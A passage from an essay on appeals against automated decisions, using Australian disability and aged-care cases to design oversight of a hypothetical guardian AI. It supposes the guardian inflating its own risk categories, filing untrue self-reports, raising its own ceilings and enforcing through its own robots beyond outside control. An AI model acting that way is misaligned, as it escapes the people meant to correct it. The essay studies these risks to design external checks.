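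Their concern about the tribunal is stronger. Under the planned rules for a new way of setting budgets, the tribunal could order a new assessment of a person's needs but could no longer change the support plan. New NDIS cases at the tribunal rose by 77 per cent in 2024–25, and 73 per cent of cases ended with a changed decision, so the power to change plans matters to many people.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) explains that, under late amendments, the agency must tell people why they have a debt, give participants 28 days to respond, and then justify any decision to recover the money. Robodebt recipients had no such explanation. The list of new safeguards does not include a pause in recovery during an appeal.

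Another amendment sets the default against the appellant. If the agency has not answered a request to reassess someone's plan after 90 days, the law treats the request as refused. The person can then seek review instead of waiting indefinitely. But the agency can keep the old plan in place by doing nothing, and its backlog moves to the reviewers.

An independent review will examine the changes, including their effect on appeal rights, in 2029, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Robodebt's online system opened in September 2016, and the government stopped relying on averaging 38 months later. A scheme just as bad could therefore begin and end before the review reports.

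Since 2024, aged care assessors in Australia have used an automated tool to decide how much support older people receive. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found assessors cannot change the result even when they consider it clinically inappropriate. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional cases in January 2027.

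Australia's new disability law makes automated methods much easier to see, but it does not limit the number of decisions or require the agency to apply the result of a successful appeal to other people.

### Could someone flood the reviewers?

A guardian AI that prevents catastrophes cannot stop working whenever its reviewers are busy. If it did, an attacker could have a chatbot write a million appeals overnight, then attack once the guardian paused. A rule that the appellant wins if reviewers miss a deadline has the same weakness, because a flood of appeals would make them miss it.

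A ceiling calculated in advance would not change during a flood of appeals, because it depends on an assumed appeal rate rather than the length of the queue. But the guardian might still reach its ceiling on a day when it needs to stop a real attack. One response is to apply ceilings and defaults only to minor restrictions. If 1 per cent of the eight million daily restrictions, or 80,000, were serious, a flood could at worst free people from the other 99 per cent.

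But the guardian would have a reason to classify more restrictions as serious, so someone else would have to define the categories and check how it used them. People in the serious category also lose the most when the guardian is wrong. Their restrictions could stay in place during an appeal, but their appeals would need a faster and more thorough review than anyone else's.

Sorting appeals by severity would keep a flood of minor appeals from delaying serious ones. If half of the people under serious restrictions appealed, reviewers would receive 40,000 such cases a day, enough work for about 15,000 people even at the pace of traffic adjudicators. Attackers could still flood reviewers with serious cases by provoking restrictions, for example by ordering banned chemicals under thousands of false names. Reviewers could limit the delay by grouping appeals with the same facts and deciding one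 from each group first. They should also reserve perhaps a tenth of their time for randomly chosen minor appeals, which might otherwise never get a hearing.

Reserve reviewers, trained in advance and called up when the queue grows, suit the surge that might follow a bad rule, when honest appeals double or triple for a few weeks. In the CAF 11 case, a standing reserve could have started on the backlog long before the special team did. No human reserve could cope with a hundred times the normal number of appeals, but AI reviewers might, at least for the types of routine case on which they had passed independent tests.

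These replies work well for minor restrictions. For serious ones, the objection still rules out automatic release, and the best remaining option is to make the wait less harmful. A guardian could withhold one chemical instead of closing the whole laboratory, and pay the staff for lost work. The objection is weak against published rulings, random audits or a duty to appeal, because none of these requires the guardian to lift a restriction while reviewers are busy.

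### Rules that need an outside authority

A guardian AI could publish its rulings, count similar ones, audit itself and correct similar cases without anyone forcing it to. A well-meaning guardian would have good reason to, since these rules help it find its own mistakes. Outsiders would still need access to a random sample of cases to know whether its reports were true.

A guardian AI could not credibly impose the other rules on itself. An enforcer that sets its own ceiling can raise it whenever it gets in the way. A duty either to follow a ruling or to appeal it requires an independent body to hear the appeal, and a default or a penalty requires someone who can make the enforcer accept it. The Dutch recovery agency missed about four out of five court deadlines, even though the courts had the full authority of the state.

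One solution is to give an outside review body control over how restrictions take effect. Chemical suppliers and computing centres could obey a minor restriction only while it had a valid permit from that body. The permit would expire at the deadline unless the review body renewed it, so the restriction would end without the guardian's cooperation. This would not work against a guardian like Goertzel's nanny, which could send its own robots to enforce the restriction. The review body would need control over the permits before anyone gave a guardian that kind of power.
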